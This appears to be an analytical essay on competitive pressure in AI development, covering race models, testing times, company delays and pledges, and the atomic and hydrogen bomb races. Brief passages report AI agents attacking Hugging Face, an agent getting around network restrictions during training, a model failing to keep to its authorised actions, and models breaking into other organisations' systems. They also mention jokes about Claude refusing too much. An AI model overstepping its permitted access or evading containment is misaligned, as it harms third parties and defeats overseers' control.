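A simplified version shows what a laggard has to weigh. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability $w$, causes a disaster with probability $d$ and otherwise loses anyway. With enmity $e$, it should deploy only if

$$e > \frac{d}{w + d}.$$

A laggard with a 30 percent chance of winning and a 20 percent chance of disaster gambles if its enmity is above 0.4. If worse technology cuts its chance of winning to 10 percent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.67. So the dangerous laggard is both hostile and nearly good enough to win, because one that can accept losing, or whose gamble would probably fail, holds back.

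The effect of the laggard catching up also depends on hostility. A hostile and capable laggard becomes safer, because it now has a fair chance of winning without taking so much risk. But a laggard that had been waiting may start to deploy risky technology once it draws level, which makes the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model with public information, where teams can't wait, a smaller gap never makes the race safer.

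The human experiment gives trailing players more reason to gamble than this model does. Its participants risked a setback only if they won or tied, whereas a state that causes a shared disaster suffers even if it would have lost the race. If real developers fear a disaster that would hit everyone, the experiment probably overstates how readily they would gamble when behind.

Making the technology safer can increase the overall risk of disaster in this model. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can build if each attempt carries a disaster risk below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which both wait as long as one of them is behind. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make disaster more likely, because both states would start taking a risk they had avoided before.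 Further improvements would eventually bring the overall risk down again.

### One reckless developer can set everyone's level

One reckless developer may make its rivals' restraint pointless. In Polborn's model, each of $N$ developers decides how loosely to restrict its AI. A looser system is more powerful, but beyond some unknown point it causes a catastrophe that harms everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the loosest system.

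A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can relax to that rival's level without adding any risk, because the loosest system already determines the danger. Relaxing also improves its chance of winning. All the developers are therefore equally strict in any equilibrium where they don't choose at random, even if some care much more about the danger than others.

If developer $i$ sets its looseness at $x_i$, it wins with probability

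$$\frac{x_i^\alpha}{\sum_j x_j^\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the decisiveness of the race. At $\alpha = 20$, a developer that is 5 percent looser than its only rival wins 73 percent of the time.

A shared level can last only if no developer wants to go beyond it. The one most tempted to do so is the one that values winning most compared with avoiding a catastrophe. Call this value $\pi$, measured as a fraction of the loss from a catastrophe. The level can then last only if

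$$\alpha\,\frac{N-1}{N^2}\,\frac{\pi}{1+\pi/N} \le \varepsilon.$$

$\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the developer with the loosest safety standards relaxes them by 1 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is too small, the added risk won't deter that developer from relaxing them.

In a race with a decisiveness of 20, suppose the most reckless developer values winning at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. With two developers, the left-hand side is 0.48, so relaxing safety by 1 percent must cut the chance of survival by at least 0.48 percent. With five, the threshold falls to 0.31, so a stricter safety level can pass the test. Polborn therefore concludes that two is the worst number of competitors. A single developer would take no avoidable risk, since it would win anyway.

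In Polborn's numerical example, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness. The two thresholds then correspond to risks of 32 percent for two developers and 24 percent for five. But the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it covers only small changes. At the 24 percent level, one of five developers could increase its looseness by 10 percent in a single jump. Its chance of winning would rise from 20 to 63 percent, while the risk of catastrophe would rise by only 2.4 percentage points, so it would gain from the jump. Ruling out such jumps raises the lowest risk that five developers can sustain to about 29 percent. Two developers are still slightly worse than five in this example.

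The most reckless developer affects the risk far more than the number of competitors does. If two developers both value winning at a hundredth of the loss from a catastrophe, they can settle at a risk of about 5 percent. If one of them instead values winning at a tenth of that loss, the lowest risk they can sustain is 32 percent. The careful developer then takes the same risk as its rival, although its own values haven't changed.

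Polborn's model predicts that careful developers will behave like reckless ones. This doesn't make reckless developers more likely to win, since each developer still wins half the time.

The outcome can also be worse than these figures suggest. A race without any restraint is always an equilibrium too, because a developer can't reduce the risk by being strict if everyone else has dropped all restraint. Polborn expects developers to find the safest equilibrium when they can see one another's choices. But if the race is decisive enough, no level of restraint can last, even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe.

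### Why two can be worse than five

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams increases the danger in most versions of their model. Polborn reaches the opposite result because he makes different assumptions about who can cause a disaster and how much a small cut in safety helps.

In the 2013 model, a team's carelessness harms it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when more compete. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond the shared level endangers everyone, including itself, whether it wins or loses. Most of this danger stays the same as more developers join.

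As the number of developers, $N$, grows, the benefit of a small cut in safety stays the same in the 2013 model without information but shrinks in Polborn's model. In Polborn's model, the benefit is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, which is 0.25 for two developers and 0.16 for five, because a slight advantage is less likely to beat several rivals than one.

Polborn's assumption about who can cause a disaster is more realistic for AI. But he also assumes that all the systems share one unknown danger point, so five equally loose systems are no more dangerous than one. If five systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 percent. Extra developers could then increase the danger even if each was a little more careful.

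Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and colleagues find that more firms mean more risk. They also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though each expects reaching the goal to leave it worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings the goal closer, but whether it makes the outcome more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size. No single number of competitors is safest in all cases, so a merger between two developers could plausibly help or harm.

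### How long do companies test their models?

Outsiders can see one form of time pressure in how long a company allows for testing before releasing a model. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model. Testers of GPT-4, released in March 2023, had six months, according to the same report. One of them said it had taken two months of testing to discover some dangerous capabilities.

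OpenAI replied that automated tests and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR had access to o3 for about three weeks, and warned that it had evaluated the model in a relatively short time with simple tools.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. A computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model overnight, and a company that has already tested several similar models knows better where to look for problems. But automation helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, the kind the GPT-4 tester described.

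These reports fit the incentive effect, because the same company tested for less time as its rivals came closer. OpenAI had few serious competitors when it tested GPT-4, whereas o3 came out three months after DeepSeek's R1. But the testing methods had also changed, and the comparison rests largely on anonymous accounts of two models. There appears to be no consistent public record of testing times across companies that would separate the two explanations.

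Other companies have been late to publish evidence of their testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the initial release as experimental, and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. A late report may mean that testing was rushed, or only that the paperwork was slow.

OpenAI's safety framework, revised that April, also allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Participants in the human experiment, who tended to choose the unsafe option after a rival did, had no such conditions to meet.

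In 2026 some developers took more time. Anthropic's six-week delay alone was longer than the time METR had to test o3. But that delay and OpenAI's slowdown in August both followed months of public alarm about AI, so they don't show that either company would have taken the extra time without that alarm.

The access that Amodei and Altman have promised to independent evaluators could also ease the time pressure. Evaluators inside a company could start work while a model is still in training, so the time between the end of training and release would matter less. They would still need time to investigate what they found, and the company would have to be willing to wait for the results.

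## What have developers lost by holding back?

Taking extra time for testing hurts a developer most if its rivals use that time to get ahead. Several companies have delayed a training run or withheld a finished model from the public, and how they fared afterward gives some idea of what they lost. The evidence is rough, because nobody knows how these companies would have done without the delay, and companies announce only some of their delays.

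### Two chatbots that stayed in the lab

Google had a capable chatbot almost three years before ChatGPT. Its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built Meena, which Google described in a paper in January 2020, and then worked on its successor, LaMDA. They wanted to let the public use it, but according to the Wall Street Journal, executives repeatedly turned them down, at least once because the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

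OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Google hurriedly announced a rival, Bard, the following February. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and shares in Google's parent company fell by about 8 percent in a day, reducing its market value by around $100 billion. Investors may have been reacting to the rushed launch as much as to Google's years of waiting.

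Google lost its chance to be first in a new market, and two researchers left who had wanted to release what they had built. It has still been able to compete, and has caught up with the leaders more than once. Safety was only one of its reasons for waiting. In December 2022, managers told staff that a mistake would harm Google's reputation more than a small startup's.

Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and released it in March 2023, the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. Amodei has since said that the company probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting. He may be overstating the loss, because a small company with few computers might not have been able to serve as many users as ChatGPT attracted. Anthropic later found its customers mainly among businesses and programmers.

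### A late warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet

A much shorter delay in February 2025 did Anthropic no visible harm. Realtid's *Lämnade OpenAI*, a Swedish article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes how Anthropic's safety team warned days before the planned launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that the model might give dangerously detailed instructions for making biological weapons. Amodei told his staff to take as long as they needed. They found the model less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it on 24 February.

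xAI had released Grok 3 a week earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 three days later, so rivals were close. But Anthropic was growing too fast for a few days to matter much. An investor's analysis in The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares new Claude hybrid LLMs with reasoning capability*, published shortly before the launch, put its market share at 24 percent, up from 12, while OpenAI's had fallen from 50 to 34.

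### Claude Mythos, February to June 2026

Anthropic gave up much more time with Claude Mythos. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei as saying that the company first had models of this class in February 2026 but didn't release them to the public until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In April it gave Mythos to about 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software.

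In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz explains that the model could find previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's important software, including every major operating system and browser. He calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public entirely. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 out of general caution, and the system turned out to be harmless.

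Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead may already have been small. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3* cites an analysis by the writer Ramez Naam in which Mythos took Anthropic from well behind OpenAI to narrowly ahead, though the researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison meant much. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail the leading private ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic held back for about that long. By October it was warning that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

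Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of a loss from holding back Mythos. Yeni Şafak reports that it grew by 145 percent in the second quarter and 45 percent in the third. Together with first-half revenue of $16.3 billion, those rates imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Revenue therefore grew faster in the quarter when Anthropic was keeping Mythos from most customers than it did once everyone could buy it. However, Anthropic was selling other popular models at the time, and it might have earned even more with Mythos.

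Amodei believes the delay also gave many companies time to prepare before AI with strong attacking abilities became widely available, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. But Tech Trenches, a newsletter highly critical of Anthropic, notes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction.

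Anthropic may have had other reasons to wait. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asks whether talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too few computers to offer the model to everyone. If computers were scarce, Anthropic gave up less than four months of sales. Mowshowitz believed the company about the danger because its partners, who could test Mythos, would soon have exposed a false claim. Their tests couldn't show whether Anthropic had enough computers to release it sooner.

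### OpenAI stops twice while Google releases

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed accidents. On 18 August, a month after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning used to prepare models for release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

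OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training. This time it paused all other training and testing that involved tool use by its most capable models, and said it would resume only once it was confident in its new safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

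OpenAI's revenue apparently kept rising. Press reports put its annualized revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion at the end of September, although the second figure came from unnamed sources. OpenAI had a new model to sell throughout September, so any loss from shelving the next one would have come later. Lawmakers were also putting pressure on the company, and carrying on as before could have been more expensive than stopping.

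Other companies reported smaller delays. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted cyber tests by outside evaluators. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents from the research firm Artificial Analysis. Cautious developers fear being overtaken like this, but the ranking doesn't prove that OpenAI's restraint put Google ahead. Google would probably have released these models anyway, and being first on one index is a narrow lead. Anthropic was also still releasing models, and Tech Trenches dates two new ones,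 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January.

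*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models until it was better at detecting misuse. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* adds that it had moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and was moving over 100 more. According to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, it also postponed the full use of one advanced model inside the company, though research continued on a smaller scale. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable.

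The direct cost of holding back is probably affordable. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, so its sales depend on regular releases. But customers can keep using the old model while they wait for the new one. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in six weeks. For illustration, if customers spent a tenth less over that period because the next model was late, the company would lose about $0.8 billion in revenue. Mowshowitz estimates that it had about $131 billion before its stock market listing raised another $81 billion.

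Computing power is another expense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay one supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. It owes this money whether or not it is training a model, but during a delay it can use the computers to serve customers or do other research.

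The possible loss of position is harder to estimate. A six-week delay is about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of the six-to-twelve-month lead that Amodei claims over Chinese models. If AI increasingly builds AI, delaying a model also delays the research it would have helped with.

### A 16 percent rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price of $83, which implies that the day's rise added roughly $260 billion to its market value.

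The share price that day is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its main global index at the close of trading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds which copy an index have to buy the shares that join it. These purchases can move Anthropic's share price a lot, because only about 6 percent of its shares were available to trade, according to the same outlet's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*.

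*Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German article for investors, reports that JPMorgan expects funds to buy about $12.7 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company joins another index, the Nasdaq 100, in December. At the 30 November price, that is about an eighth of the shares sold in the listing.

Index purchases don't fully explain the rise either. MSCI had announced its decision about ten days earlier, so traders had time to buy in advance. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) reports that SpaceX's shares fell by nearly 7 percent on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Anthropic's shares were also already recovering. They had risen 24 percent, from $73.85 on 25 November to $91.88 at the close of the last trading day before the essay.

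Tech Trenches accepts that it can't separate these causes but concludes that investors didn't see a six-week delay as costly. Even that conclusion is too strong, because compulsory purchases could have hidden a fall in price and investors already knew about the delay.

### The same delay in the prospectus

On 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic had disclosed in its listing prospectus that it had delayed training a model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to its business and warned that such precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take them.

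In the essay, Amodei described what appears to be the same delay, but presented it as a step that other companies might copy. The tone changed partly because the law requires a company to tell investors what might reduce its profits. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that companies going public commonly list many risks. Calling the delay a risk doesn't mean that Anthropic regretted it.

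The accounts also differ on the reason for the delay. The passage that EconoTimes describes gives theft as the reason, whereas Amodei adds alignment. A company has a strong commercial reason to stop rivals from stealing a model that was expensive to train, so this kind of security only partly counts as safety in Dafoe's sense. Checking a model's alignment beyond what customers demand fits his definition much better. How strongly the delay indicates that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices therefore depends on how its staff divide the six weeks between security and alignment, which the company hasn't made public.

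Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But Amodei said Anthropic was already delaying a model on its own.

### Can outsiders verify a pause?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and nobody outside will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides which work counts as that rather than as making models more capable.

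A reader called Archimedes raised a more specific doubt in a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and now need its computers for their later stages of training, in which case the pause would be part of its normal schedule. This suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. Developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that Anthropic had put off another model, Claude 3.5 Opus, indefinitely, at a time when building larger models was bringing smaller gains.

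There are still reasons to believe the company. Even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences. Another LessWrong reader, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would speak out if the pause were a sham. Several people have left AI companies and criticised them publicly, so the risk of exposure is a real deterrent, although an employee may not know the whole training schedule.

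Outsiders can check a withheld release much more easily than a pause in training, because customers notice when a model becomes available.

| Case | What outsiders can confirm | What depends on the company's word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Partners had it in April and the public in June | That it was ready in February |
| OpenAI's training pauses | When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | Which training stopped, and for how long |
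| Anthropic's pretraining delay | That it told investors of a delay in October | The planned date, the new date and what the computers did in between |

Independent evaluators inside the companies could fill some of these gaps if they could see training schedules and records of computer use. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

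### When caution pays

Developers could recover the cost of caution if customers preferred a supplier they trusted, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Yeni Şafak reports that in August Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending on Vercel, a platform for developers, even though cheaper open models processed more than half of the text. Those customers paid extra for Claude, but probably because it worked better. Strict safeguards can also drive customers away. Amodei says that biologists joke about how much Claude refuses to discuss, and that rivals use these refusals to sell their own models.

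Developers have lost staff both by holding back and by pushing ahead. The builders of Google's chatbot left because the company wouldn't release it, while Leike left OpenAI because he thought it cared too much about releasing products. Restraint seems to attract some people, such as Amodei's recruits, but Coxon and Benton left Anthropic within months of the release of Mythos. Holding back one model didn't satisfy them because they thought the whole race was too dangerous.

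The best commercial argument for caution is that accidents cause delays too. OpenAI had to stop training twice and shelve a model. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, estimates that safety problems delayed OpenAI for about as long as Anthropic chose to wait. A company that plans its delay can choose when to pause and which work to stop. But Anthropic's own models had also broken into other organisations' systems that year, so it had accidents despite its reputation for care.

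A careful developer that falls behind may also lose influence over how others build AI. RogerDearnaley gives an example in which AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and 60 percent if anyone else does. He concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet, but a short delay could still be worthwhile. If Anthropic has a 40 percent chance of building the decisive system, and waiting six weeks lowers this to 35 percent, the overall chance of a good outcome falls from 68 to 67 percent. The delay is worth it if the extra work raises the chance that Anthropic's own system turns out well from 80 to at least about 83 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out any effect on rivals, who might copy the delay or speed up.

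The cases so far fit the view that a short delay usually does little harm to a company near the front that already has good products to sell. None of the delays in 2025 or 2026 visibly reduced a company's revenue or pushed it out of the race. The developers of the two chatbots held back before ChatGPT lost more, because a new market opened while they waited. A developer can't know in advance which kind of delay it is choosing. If recursive self-improvement turns out to be as decisive as some developers expect, a six-week delay at the wrong moment could harm a developer far more than any delay has so far.

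### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its first responsible scaling policy to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities, regardless of what its rivals did. It dropped this promise in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now says it would not hold back in this way without a significant lead over its competitors.

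Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that dangerous abilities were harder to measure than it had expected, that governments had done little, and that a company couldn't meet some of the strictest requirements alone. It said it would publish safety plans and regular risk reports in place of the old promise.

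Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time that the change showed methods for judging and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without fixed limits, the danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm. In October, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, accused Anthropic of, among other things, quietly changing its safety commitments. He suggested that Anthropic's staff would have condemned OpenAI for the same conduct. Amodei was answering this criticism when he described the sacrifice over Mythos.

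The change is unusually direct evidence of the incentive effect, because Anthropic, still under its founders, weakened its own promise and named competition as a main reason. But its other reasons could have led to a similar change even without rivals, because a rule that depends on measuring dangerous abilities is hard to apply if nobody can measure them well. Anthropic also gave up little when it made the original promise. The company was small, its models were far from the limits in the policy, and the promise apparently never forced it to stop training.

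In the month when Anthropic dropped the pledge, it was already keeping a Mythos-class model from the public, and it later delayed pretraining as well. So competition seems to have made the company less willing to make commitments in advance, but it still held back when it judged the danger serious and could wait without losing much.

A developer that follows the new policy will be most careful when it has a comfortable lead and least careful in a close race, as in the 2013 model with public information. If a rival is clearly ahead by January, Anthropic will have to decide whether to extend its latest delay without the lead its policy now requires.

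## What do earlier races run in a crisis suggest?

Under its new policy, Anthropic has to judge how far ahead of its rivals it is before it decides how cautious it can be. People had to make similar judgments with little information in the races for the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles, and later in two financial booms and the race for Covid-19 vaccines. Some were badly wrong. The useful questions in each case are who joined, who left or lost their position, who gained, and whether the rival was really close.

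### The race against a German bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. Then chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and he began to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging him to support American research. As Belfield (2022) recounts in *Are you really in a race?*, Szilárd later opposed nuclear weapons for decades. He helped start the American project only because he thought he was racing Hitler.

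The same fear led many other physicists to join, especially Jewish refugees. A few refused to take part, including Lise Meitner, who had helped explain how uranium splits, and Franco Rasetti, a former colleague of Enrico Fermi.

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable until 1942. The historian Mark Walker, writing for the Deutsches Museum, judges that the German and American projects were comparable until that summer, with similar results. But German Army Ordnance had already concluded that the research couldn't affect the outcome of the war, and had handed it to a civilian agency. The Americans went on to build huge factories and the Los Alamos laboratory, while the Germans never got a reactor working.

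Neither side knew how far the other had got. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that the Germans knew as much as he did. The warning also supported his case for a faster American programme. Werner Heisenberg made a similar case to German leaders that year. According to Walker, he didn't promise a bomb in time to win the war but argued that Germany should continue its research because the Americans were probably doing the same.

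By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was not a serious threat. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this as final while other explanations remained possible. In November 1944, when the Americans had been racing alone for more than two years, a team searching captured laboratories found that Germany had no bomb and wasn't likely to have one soon.

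### Three chances in a million

The Manhattan Project's leaders also accepted a danger to everyone on Earth. In 1942 Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, suggested that an atomic explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the oceans. Compton recalls in his memoir, which Polborn quotes, thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Yet he and Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, continued the work while they tried to estimate the risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* attributes that decision to their worry about the Germans.

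In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the limit as one in three million, which would be nine times as strict, but other accounts agree on three in a million.

Probably nobody ever calculated the chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the air. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, examined the technical report on the question, which Emil Konopinski and colleagues wrote in 1946, after the first bombs had exploded. The report gives strong physical reasons why the air wouldn't ignite, but no probability and no basis for calculating one. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary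 that Compton had made his figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

Polborn objects that the main risk was a wrong choice of model, which no calculation inside the model could reveal. Physicists made this kind of mistake in 1954, when the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was two and a half times as powerful as predicted because the designers had treated one ingredient, lithium-7, as almost inert. Polborn suggests that 1 percent might have been a realistic estimate of the chance of igniting the atmosphere. That seems high, since Konopinski's argument relied on well-established physics and left a large margin for error.

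Compton's limit shows how much risk he was prepared to accept, whatever the true risk was. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all equals about 7,000 expected deaths. That is far fewer than the tens of millions who died in the war, but it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Kent argues that people with no stake in an experiment should help to set such limits well in advance. Compton, one of the project's leaders, chose the limit himself and then reported that the project had met it.

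Hitler may have been more cautious on this point than the people racing him. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg couldn't say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the Earth into a glowing star. But Speer wrote this long after the war, and Germany's shortage of time, workers and raw materials is enough to explain why it didn't try to build a bomb.

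### Why only Joseph Rotblat left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls hearing Groves say at a dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. When it became clear later that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

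Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project for this reason. Some colleagues told him they wanted to see whether the physics worked, and would discuss how to use the bomb after the first test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists there had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide.

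Rotblat's departure had almost no influence on those who stayed, partly because they didn't know why he had gone. Security officers had a thick file of allegations that he planned to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that most of it was invented, but the head of intelligence insisted that he keep his reasons for leaving to himself. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Belfield quotes a later account in which officials threatened to deport him if he talked, though Rotblat says only that he was told not to discuss his reasons. By contrast, when Coxon left Anthropic in 2026, his reasons reached millions of people overnight.

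The United States gained a four-year monopoly on atomic bombs. American physicists gained money and influence, but they had less control over the weapon. In July 1945 Szilárd and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman to use the bomb only after Japan had refused to surrender, but it never reached him.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–54

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Physicists had often predicted that this would take about five years from Hiroshima, but Los Alamos had assumed in its planning that it would take until 1952. Several scientists then called for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that only three senior physicists had worked on the hydrogen bomb between 1947 and 1949, one of them for a month and Teller for about two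 months.

Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, physicists at Berkeley, told a leading senator that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing a hydrogen bomb. They had no evidence of a Soviet project, but they reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was an authority on the light elements the bomb would use, and that a country behind in ordinary atomic bombs had every incentive to get the hydrogen bomb first. Kapitsa had in fact left the Soviet bomb project in 1945 after quarrelling with its head. At Los Alamos, the physicist John Manley argued that Americans knew so little about Soviet progress that they should stop guessing at a timetable and work as fast as their resources allowed.

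Teller wrote that if the Soviets demonstrated a hydrogen bomb first, the American position would be "hopeless". He added that if the United States lost, it would matter little whether the reason was Soviet brilliance or the "exaggerated caution and thoroughness" of his own colleagues.

He travelled to Cornell to recruit Bethe, who seriously considered joining. Bethe then talked with the physicist Victor Weisskopf about what a war with such weapons would be like. They agreed that even if their side won, the world left afterwards wouldn't be the one they wanted to preserve, and Bethe decided not to join.

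Oppenheimer chaired a meeting of the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers in Washington at the end of October. All eight who attended opposed a crash programme. Six thought the United States should never build the weapon, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted it to ask other countries to promise not to build one either. The majority argued that a large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. If they were right, coming second would not have been hopeless. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would build the bomb if the Americans did, but not if they didn't.

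The commission voted three to two against an all-out effort, but President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would pursue the bomb. He reportedly decided in a meeting of about seven minutes, after asking whether the Russians could build one.

The Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, but they weren't ahead of the Americans. A Soviet team that included Andrei Sakharov had been studying the bomb since 1948. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, and the Americans tested it in November 1952. The Soviets tested a weaker kind in 1953 and a comparable one in November 1955, three years after the Americans. Sakharov later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity, and exploited it. Sakharov couldn't know what Stalin would have done, but he was better placed than Oppenheimer to judge.

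Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, and with it his influence on weapons policy. Galison and Bernstein write that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb came to haunt him, and the board that heard his case criticised his attitude to it. But the commission based its final decision on his character and his past association with communists, so this is not a clear case of a race removing a cautious leader. In 2022 the US energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair. Rabi, who had also opposed a crash programme, succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the advisers.

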